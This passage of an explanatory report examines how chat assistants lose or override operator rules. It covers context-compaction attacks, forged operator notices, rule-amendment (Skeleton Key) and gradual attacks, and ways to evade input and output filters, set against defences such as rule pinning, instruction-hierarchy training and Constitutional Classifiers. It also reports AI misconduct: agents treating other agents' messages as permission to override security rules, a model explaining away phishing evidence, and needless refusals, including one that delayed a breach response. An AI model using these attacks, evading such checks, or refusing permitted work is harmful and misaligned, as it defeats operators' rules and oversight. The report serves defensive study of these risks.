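Yue's emails, the inbox experiment and the coding sessions involved no attacker, and the rules were lost through ordinary use. An attacker who can lengthen the conversation has some control over when this happens. They can fill the context window, wait for the application to shorten the history, and then make the forbidden request. If the rule survives the first compaction, they can add more text to force another.

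This does little to help the shop's customer if the application pins the system prompt. The customer might still push an earlier refusal out of the context window, where it would otherwise make the model less likely to comply, but none of the three studies tested this. Compaction could also hurt the attacker by removing an amendment the assistant had accepted.

Of the three studies, only Chen's included an attacker, who controlled documents or tool results that the agent read. The attacker tried to keep the rule out of the summary by adding either a large amount of harmless text or instructions for the summariser to omit the rule. Across all seven models, agents broke the rule in 26% of trials with the first method and 28% with the second. Neither figure is higher than the 30% for compaction without an attacker.

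The average understates what an attacker could do, because some models that kept the rule in ordinary use lost it under attack. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke rules in 4% of trials after normal compaction and in 19% when harmless text was added. The test also couldn't measure one of the main advantages of extra text, triggering compaction, because Chen's program always compacted the conversation.

Chen then tried six versions of the attack on three models and reported the best result for each. On tasks involving company policies, violation rates reached 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek. A large document with no instruction to the summariser produced rates of 40%, 40% and 85%, so part of the effect came from the document itself. Reporting the best of six results also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on a first attempt. Chen tested the optimised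 attack on only three of the seven models, but writes that it defeats every model.

These results are close to the shop's situation but don't reproduce it. Chen's attacker put text in material that an agent read during a task, whereas a customer writes directly in the chat. None of the three studies measures how often a customer could remove a rule from a shop assistant just by making the conversation longer.

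### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most obvious remedy is to tell the summariser to preserve rules. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to the general prompt and tested it on the chat conversations, rule retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The summaries still lost most of the rules.

In Chen's Constraint Pinning, the application keeps an exact copy of each rule outside the conversation history, adds it back after every compaction, and checks that the rule is still in the context. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, both in ordinary use and against the two basic attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation.

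Pinning works only if the application can identify the rule and quote it. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction meant to last beyond the current task to a list. After compaction, the application appends the list to the summary. This method retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds in total.

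Both methods protect a rule from deletion, but other text can still lead the model to ignore it. Chen tested pinning against a forged operator notice in recent text that the application had not yet summarised, and violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as the operator's and stating that nothing in the conversation could override it reduced violations only to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules that does not depend on text in the model's context.

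An automatic list of user instructions could even help an attacker. If a customer asks the assistant to make a lasting exception to its rule, the small model might store that request, and the application would repeat it after every compaction. Wang and colleagues did not test hostile users. The shop could reduce this risk by keeping its own rules in the system prompt and labelling the list as the customer's, but the assistant would still have to give the shop's rules priority.

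## Training models to keep their rules against later turns

Even when the shop's rule is still in the context, the assistant has to give it priority over whatever the customer writes later. Developers train models to do this with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that determines which instruction a model follows when two conflict.

### From three levels to a chain of command

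Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in April 2024. Their version had three levels: the system message, the user's message, and the output of tools such as web search. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that should refuse a user's request for a PIN because the system message tells it not to reveal the PIN.

Wallace's group wanted models to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranked ones. Ignoring every instruction from a less trusted source would be simpler, but many of those instructions are harmless, and ignoring them can make the product worse, as Willison (2024) notes in a summary of the proposal.

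Early training of this kind had little effect on common prompt injections when the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in July 2024. He concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

OpenAI later added a developer message between the system message and the user's message. An operator such as the shop now ranks above its customers but below OpenAI. The company's Model Spec calls the whole arrangement the chain of command, and gives an authority level both to each instruction and to each of the Spec's own policies. The levels differ in how a conversation can change them, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains:

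- Root and system rules are hard limits that no developer or user can override.
- Developer and user instructions apply within those limits, with the developer's first.
- User-level defaults, such as truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Guidelines, such as tone, can also change by implication.

The assistant can therefore become more casual after an hour of friendly chat, but it should still follow the rule about the discount code, which is a developer instruction.

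When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. An operator needs this to update its own rules, but it also makes forgery more rewarding. If the assistant mistook a customer's fake notice for a real developer message, the notice would replace the shop's rule.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". However, the policy on controlling side effects, which matters mostly for agents, moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly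 override it.

The new text also has a longer discussion of following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In principle, this gives a model reason to reject an amendment that keeps a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

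### The feasible-set rule

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, define the hierarchy as a procedure for narrowing down the possible replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Starting with the system role and moving down through developer, user and tool, the procedure updates the set of allowed replies:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
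- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower role's instructions therefore count only if some reply can satisfy them together with everything that ranks higher.

If the system message contains nothing relevant and the shop's developer message forbids stating the code, the allowed replies are all those that don't contain the code.

- The customer asks for an answer in French. Many French replies don't contain the code, so the two sets overlap, and the assistant has to choose a reply from the overlap.
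- The customer asks for the code. Every reply that satisfies this request contains the code, so there is no overlap. The assistant ignores the request and can give any reply without the code, such as a refusal.

The formula is less clear about a customer who asks for the code and a reply in French in the same message. It treats the user's instructions as a single set, so the conflict over the code would also cancel the request for French. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) avoids this by comparing instructions one at a time and dropping only those that conflict with a higher-ranked one. Under its definition, the assistant should reply in French and refuse to give the code.

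A model that applied the feasible-set rule perfectly could, oddly, agree to every amendment in a Skeleton Key attack without acting on any. When the customer proposes an exception and asks the assistant to confirm it, the assistant may do so because a confirmation doesn't contain the code. When the customer then asks for the code, again no reply satisfies both the request and the original rule, so the assistant has to withhold it. A real model only approximates the feasible-set rule, and its own earlier agreement may make it more likely to give out the code, so it would be safer for the assistant to decline the amendment at once.

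The operator's wording also affects what the rule covers. A reply that gives only the first half of the code doesn't break a rule against stating the code, so the shop should also forbid hints and partial versions.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Using this method to teach an instruction hierarchy has three common problems. The model may break a rule because the task is too hard, not because it misjudged the conflict between instructions. The judge may score replies wrongly. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever the word "password" appears.

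Guo and colleagues used simple tasks and scored the replies with short programs. They give examples of why they didn't use a language model as the judge. In one, the system message asked for one of three labels in lower case, and a developer message called for different capitalisation. The model correctly wrote "positive", but the judge scored the attack as successful.

Each task starts as a skeleton with a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a grading program. A language model writes the skeletons, along with some sample replies that should pass and others that should fail. The researchers discard any skeleton whose program misclassifies the samples, then review the rest by hand. The instructions include writing valid JSON, avoiding certain words, and keeping a PIN or password secret. Some tasks combine two to six of these.

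Another group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, to discourage needless refusals. For example, the trained model must keep a PIN secret, and the user asks for a dummy PIN to test something. An attacker model rewrites the request to sound like an attempt to get the real PIN, and the trained model fails if it refuses.

During training, an attacker model fills the empty slot:

1. The attacker reads the high-priority instruction and writes a message meant to make the trained model break it.
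2. A tool puts the message in the slot, runs the current version of the trained model, and reports whether the reply passed, sometimes with the reply itself.
3. The attacker revises its message and tries again, until it stops or reaches a fixed limit on tries.
4. The last message goes into the training prompt. The trained model writes several replies, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights.

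The attacker model has no safety training, and its weights never change. Its messages still get harder to resist because it tests them on the latest version of the model being trained. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the trained model does not lose other skills.

The grading programs can miss leaks. The one in the published PIN example counts only the exact four digits in order as a leak. A model that spelled the PIN out in words would pass, so that task doesn't train it to avoid doing so. Other tasks in the set cover partial PINs and passwords, but the trained model might still reveal a discount code to a customer who asks for it written backwards.

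### Results and costs

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The table compares the two models. "Robustness" is the share of conflicts between instructions in which the model followed the higher-ranked one.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against adaptive human testers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
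| Unsafe replies, with safety rules in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Password game (TensorTrust), developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Internal conversations, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| Internal conversations, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| Internal conversations, system against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

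The human test is the hardest of these for a defender. The 127 paid testers could refine their attacks after seeing each result, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. They spent an average of 33 attempts on each task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. Training reduced the share of tasks they broke from 36.2% to 11.7%, and the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%. In the shop example, stealing the code would become tedious instead of easy, but a patient customer with a free account might still get it.

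The researchers also tested a stronger attacker by reversing the reward and training a GPT-5 model without safeguards to break GPT-5-Mini-R, whose weights they froze. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed throughout training. The gains in the table therefore hold against attackers with limited time, but nobody has shown how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

In a chat test with questions like those users ask ChatGPT, the trained model beat o1 less often than it had before the training. Its science scores did not change, and its competition mathematics score rose by a point. The harmless look-alike tasks did much to prevent needless refusals. When the researchers removed these tasks, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model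 that refuses too much can easily seem loyal to its operator, and a team that tests only for leaks would not notice the needless refusals.

Training also changes how reminders affect a model. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the attacker's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with a slight loss of ability. For GPT-5-Mini-R, such reminders brought small gains with a larger loss of ability, and some made it both less robust and less capable. An operator that moves to a better-trained model should therefore retest its old reminders.

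The lack of improvement on conflicts between system and developer messages matters little to the shop, whose dispute is with a customer, but more to OpenAI, because developers who use its API write the developer messages.

### How much of the evidence is multi-turn

Most of this training does not use multi-turn attacks. In the tasks that Guo and colleagues print, one system or developer message is followed by one slot for the attacker. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary of the same work, also describes each task as one message from a higher role and one from a lower role. Kariyappa and Suh, who adapted the tasks, write that the templates already contain some harmless conversation before the slot, so some tasks may be longer than the printed examples, but the attacker still controls only one message.

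The attacker model revises its message many times, but each version goes into the same position in a fresh conversation. The human testers attacked the same kinds of task, so their results also seem to describe repeated single messages. In either case, the trained model's input doesn't include its earlier refusals or concessions.

The exception is OpenAI's internal set of multi-turn conversations, written by people attacking earlier OpenAI models. It supplied the three rows on conflicts between roles. The improvement from 83% to 95% in conflicts with users is encouraging because the shop's rule would also be in a developer message. But if the researchers replayed the recorded conversations, the attackers could not respond to the new model the way a customer in a live chat can.

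The four routes to the discount code also have very unequal coverage. Guo and colleagues tested forged notices separately, using fake system messages that did not come from the training attacker, and report clear gains. They do not report separate results for requests to amend a rule, and they do not vary the length of a conversation. A model trained this way has probably learned to distrust a fake notice more than its own earlier agreement.

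### Marking the role of every token

Chat templates mark a message's role only at its start and end. Wu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Guo and colleagues, proposed marking the role on every token.

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. With segment embeddings, it learns a second list for each role and adds the two:

xᵢ = E(tokenᵢ) + S(roleᵢ)

Here E is the usual embedding of token i, S is the embedding of the role that token came from, and xᵢ is the input to the first layer. The word "code" would have the same E in the shop's rule and in a customer's message, but a different S.

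If a customer forges a notice from management, every word of it still carries the user's embedding. But the model has to learn to rank instructions by the embedding, and role confusion suggests that a text's style can compete with such a signal. The method also doesn't protect against forged assistant turns, because they would get the assistant's embedding.

In the IHDec comparison, segment embeddings (listed as ISE) helped Llama 3.1 8B in single-turn conflicts but made it worse in multi-turn ones. This result comes from one small model. The shop could not add segment embeddings to a commercial model itself, because the method requires changing the model and retraining it.

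### Training models to reason about conflicts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, so developers can train it to compare instructions in those steps. VerIH (Zheng et al., 2025) is based on this idea.

VerIH builds on IFEval, a collection of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. It treats the original instruction as higher-ranked, adds a generated lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with it, and uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that satisfy the original. Guo and colleagues argue that many of these tasks are hard for reasons other than the conflict, that the method risks needless refusals, and that its fixed attacks are easier than adaptive ones. They have a competing dataset, but the two do differ in whether the attacks adapt. VerIH still doubled Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score in the IHDec comparison,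 though the model continued to resolve about half the conflicts incorrectly.

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model can then recall a policy without having it in the context window, so a long chat cannot push the policy out. However, the model may recall the policy incompletely or misapply it.

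OpenAI calls deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete. It says a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations that training did not cover. For example, a model might learn to reject messages that sound like attacks instead of checking who has authority. It would then resist a crudely forged message but accept a politely worded rule change from someone with no authority to make it.

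### Naming the right rule and breaking it

Reasoning also lets researchers see where a failure begins. Kariyappa and Suh divide a correct reply into three steps. The model must notice the relevant instructions, decide which takes priority, and write a reply that follows that decision.

The first step is hard because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and not in another. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email, a question in the email is just part of the text to summarise. But if the user wants a reply, the agent has to respond to the question, and answering it may break a company rule against sharing information.

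The researchers tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a final user message, with 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges in between. Each length had 541 conflicts over format and wording and 1,860 over safety, including attempts to extract secrets. A program checked the replies. When a reply broke the rule, another language model read the reasoning and identified the first step that went wrong.

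Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially over format and wording, and changed the kind of failure. When Qwen failed with no turns between the two instructions, its reasoning mostly mentioned both, but the model followed the wrong one. As the conversation grew, its reasoning increasingly left out the system's instruction. Gemma's failures shifted in the same direction, though it failed less often.

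Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed differently on the safety conflicts. In most of its errors there, its reasoning identified the right rule and gave it priority, but its reply still broke the rule. The number of failures rose modestly as conversations got longer.

One test case closely resembles the shop's problem. The system message contained a secret access code and an instruction never to include it in a reply. The user then asked the model to describe the system's instructions in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. The model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the access code, but then included it in the pseudocode. In later tests, some refusals also quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

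A reminder would probably do little to prevent this kind of failure, since the model had not forgotten the rule. More training in ranking sources might not help much either, because the model had ranked them correctly. It needs to learn to check every part of its reply against its decision. The evidence is limited, though, because the reasoning a model writes may not reflect the computation that produces its reply. Kariyappa and Suh treat that reasoning as useful but imperfect evidence.

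A smaller experiment shows the same gap between recognising a conflict and acting on it. The system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and after some unrelated conversation the user asked for the previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one unrelated exchange and in none after eight. But when the researchers asked Gemma whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, even in the longer conversations.

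### Conflicts between whole tasks

The conflicts in a training set may be too similar. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) divided tasks into goals, which define what to do, and constraints, which restrict how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullet points" is a constraint. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

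To fill the gap, the researchers paired simple text-processing instructions so that each applied to the message containing the other. For example, the system message might be "Reverse the words in the user's message," and the user's message might be "Count the words in the system message." The model should output the words of the user's message in reverse order. If it outputs a number, it has followed the user's message instead of the system message.

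The researchers wrote a program for every instruction, so they could compute both the right and the wrong answer exactly. If the system message s contains instruction Tᵢ and the user message u contains Tⱼ, the two answers are

y⁺ = Tᵢ(u) and y⁻ = Tⱼ(s)

They generated 9,544 such pairs and trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the model favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did before. For each pair it minimises

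L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the method reacts to differences from the original model.

The two models were Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B. The researchers measured conflict resistance as a model's score on a task with conflicting instructions divided by its score on the same task without the conflict. Training on the new examples alone raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Training on them together with part of NVIDIA's training set gave averages 18.0 and 10.5 points higher than training on that part alone. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points either way.

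These are large gains from examples that look nothing like a normal chat. The researchers attribute them to the model learning to treat a lower-ranked message as material to work on, even when the message contains instructions. That habit should help against commands hidden in web pages and documents. A shop assistant's situation is different, because most of what its customers write is instructions it should follow. The discount-code conflict is also between a constraint and a goal, a type of conflict the older training sets already covered.

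Some scores exceeded 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. The researchers interpret this as excessive defensiveness. They did not test attackers who adapted to the trained models, so the method cannot yet be compared with IH-Challenge on that point.

### More levels than roles

Four or five levels may be too few. If a shop adds its assistant to a group chat with a manager, a sales clerk and a customer, all three write in the user role. Messages between agents raise a similar problem. According to Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, when OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026, some agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override their security instructions.

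In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a ranking of instructions with as many as 12 levels. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model to follow the lower-numbered one in a conflict. The benchmark contains 853 tasks, half of them in coding, where the instructions disagree on matters such as indentation and variable names. None of the instructions is an attack.

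The best of 13 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as protecting a system prompt. The scoring accounts for some of the difference. A coding task has six winning instructions on average, and a model has to follow all of them and write working code. A model that followed each of the six 87% of the time, independently, would follow all six 43% of the time.

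Adding levels lowered accuracy even when the number of winning instructions stayed the same. When the researchers went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, whose accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with a lot of it.

Models also reacted to small shifts in the priority numbers that kept their order the same and should have made no difference. For five of six models, these shifts changed the outcome on at least 8% of tasks, so the models were not simply comparing the numbers.

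The greater danger for the shop is that these tags are ordinary text, so a customer could forge one just like a system notice. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to later work. Removing tags from customers' messages would help, but look-alike tags would still be a problem, as look-alike role markers are.

### Rules that are not in the context

The hierarchy ranks only messages, so it doesn't cover refusals learned in safety training. In the feasible-set rule, B₀ contains every possible reply, including instructions for explosives. If a user asks for those instructions and no message forbids them, the rule permits the reply, so something other than the rule has to make the model refuse.

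The fall in unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7% does not contradict this, because Guo and colleagues put written safety rules in the system prompt. They suggest that the training helped because those rules made an unsafe user request conflict with a higher-ranked message. The result shows that GPT-5-Mini-R follows written safety rules well, but it is little evidence of how firmly the model would refuse without them.

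A provider can use this by writing its most important safety rules into the system message as well as training them into the weights. A user who claims that the rules have changed would then have to overcome both. But written rules can lose influence as the conversation grows. They also protect the provider from API users only if the model ranks the system message above the developer message, and the training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between those two messages.

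Gradual attacks such as Crescendo, which never mention a rule, are also difficult for the hierarchy. If the prohibition is only in the weights, the context contains no conflicting instructions for the model to rank. Safety training has to teach the model to recognise where the conversation is heading and stop on its own. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec makes the same division. It requires models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer.

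## Filters and limits outside the model

A trained model can still misjudge who has the authority to change its rules, so developers add checks that don't rely on its judgement. If a customer persuades a shop's chat assistant to make an exception, a separate program can still check the assistant's replies against the original rules.

### Why a separate checker keeps its own rules

As before, the chat model's reply is rₜ = M(qₜ | s, Hₜ₋₁). A separate checker, C, gives a verdict

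vₜ = C(xₜ | p)

where p is the checker's own instructions and xₜ is the text it has to judge. An amendment that the assistant accepts goes into the history, H, and leaves p unchanged. The checker may see the amendment as part of x, but the assistant's promise to follow it doesn't appear there as the checker's own words.

This protection lasts only while the checker treats x as material to judge. A language model may fail to do this, as Willison's example from 2022 showed. The problem persists. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that AI models reviewing code detected malicious scripts less often when the scripts contained text addressed to the models.

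A false claim can also mislead a checker without giving it any instruction. A checker that has to decide whether the customer was entitled to the code must assess the same story that convinced the assistant. It is safer to have the checker decide only whether the reply contains the code, because the customer's reasons for wanting it are then irrelevant.

Anthropic also uses a method without this separation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies. The system adds a short instruction, i, and the same model answers it:

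vₜ = M(i | s, Hₜ)

In its self-assessment, Claude names the type of any harm, assigns a priority for human review and records whether it refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separately prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

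When a chat model reviews its own conversation after a policy-reset attack, the amended rules are in its history. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that an attack which gets past the model's training may also get past its review, whereas a small moderation model understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the chat model. A case from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, illustrates this risk. A model described a user's bulk-email plan as close to phishing, but dropped its objection when the user claimed that the recipients were already his own users, and made up an explanation for evidence to the contrary. A model that has explained away such evidence seems unlikely to report the conversation.

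But a model can recognise a conflict and still fail to act on it, as Gemma did in Kariyappa and Suh's test. The 78% figure covers all kinds of misuse together, so it doesn't measure how well a model judges a conversation in which it has just accepted an amendment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments only select conversations for later review, and other safeguards do the blocking.

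### What each check can see

Besides a carefully worded system prompt, Microsoft recommended three defences against Skeleton Key that work outside the model: an input filter, an output filter and abuse monitoring. The assessments below infer what each defence can catch from the content it examines, because red-teaming studies rarely report separate results for each one.

An input filter that reads only the latest message can catch a proposed amendment or a forged notice if the wording resembles known attacks. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, is on by default for models it hosts in its Azure catalogue, and Microsoft advises developers to choose the strictest setting. Such a filter misses forged history because the invented replies are in earlier messages. It also has little to detect in dilution and deletion, where the customer writes about shoes or pastes in a long but harmless document.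 The final request may reveal the attack, but only if the filter is set up to recognize its subject as forbidden.

An output filter checks the reply, and a reply that states the code looks the same whether the assistant accepted an exception, believed a forgery, gave the rule too little weight or never saw it. This makes output filtering the most general of the three. Its weakness is that the model can express forbidden content in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

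A classifier that processes the whole exchange can use the messages that set up a disguise to interpret the disguised reply. It can also evaluate a proposed amendment together with the assistant's acceptance. Forged history may cause it to misidentify who wrote a message, but the final reply is genuine and can still be checked. Dilution and deletion don't remove the classifier's own rules, because those aren't in the conversation, although a very long exchange could make the important part harder to find.

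Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across an account's conversations. It can detect a customer who tries a new story in each of ten chats, whichever route the stories use, but possibly only after one has worked. It is also weaker when the attacker has several accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its output, often through networks of fraudulent accounts.

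Monitoring also produces many false alarms. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that reads the full sequence of an AI agent's actions. Reviewers examined 610 sessions it had flagged in the company's internal data, confirmed 21, and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work. A larger share of flags might be correct on public traffic, since a company's own staff are mostly honest, but a shop that blocked every flagged customer would mostly block innocent ones.

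### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented filters are those Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals.

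A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and used a model to generate further attacks, including multi-turn ones. They then trained two classifiers on the examples along with a large amount of harmless text:

- The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers.
- The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

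The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in the area. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of them got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. An error in the surrounding software made one reported attack seem successful by letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

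This early version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical one. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

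Further testing exposed a weakness in judging input and output separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in substitute words that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

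### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation. This classifier needed more compute, so they next used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only about 10% of it to a larger one.

In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. Like the role probes described earlier, it reads the chat model's hidden states, which the model computes anyway. At each token, it calculates

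P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents a single odd word from triggering an alarm. If the score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

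The table compares the four designs. A breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
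| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that overhead would add about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The gain in security is less certain. The 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four breaches at the first generation's rate, so finding only one breach could be partly luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside experts found some universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using considerable effort and automated tools.

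The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which it ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first generation, which refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

Conversations pose a particular problem for the probe because it depends on the chat model's internal activity, which the conversation itself produces. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. But the two earlier studies of internal activity during multi-turn attacks give conflicting evidence on whether harm becomes harder or easier to detect there. If a gradual attack such as Crescendo made the activity look harmless to the probe,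 the system wouldn't pass the exchange to the separate classifier. In one set of tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues limited conversations to 20,000 tokens, far fewer than a long chat can contain.

Automated attacks are improving too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company reached its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The comparison used Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. The company can use the results to strengthen its filters, but outsiders with similar tools could search just as widely.

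### Blocking too much

A provider can make a filter safer by letting it block more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

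Switching to a weaker model also limits what an attacker gains from a policy reset. The weaker model might accept the same policy amendment, but it has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. Switching doesn't protect a discount code, which a weaker model can reveal just as easily.

A provider can also update a filter to block a particular attack faster than it can train a new model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, a new Fable 5 classifier blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls. That figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones.

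Excessive blocking can also harm security. During the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse evidence from the attack, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos.

### Rules that the provider's filter does not know

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each trained or prompted to detect a specific type of violation. Anthropic lists three blocked areas for Fable 5: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. A polite message containing a discount code falls into none of them. Nothing about the code shows that it is secret, so a classifier that stops every question about weapons would let the message through.

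The shop therefore needs its own check. A simple one could work as follows:

1. The server holds the reply until it is complete. If it showed the text as the model wrote it, the customer might see most of the code before the check reacted.
2. The program converts a copy of the reply to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation.
3. It searches the copy for the code and for obvious variants, such as the code backwards.
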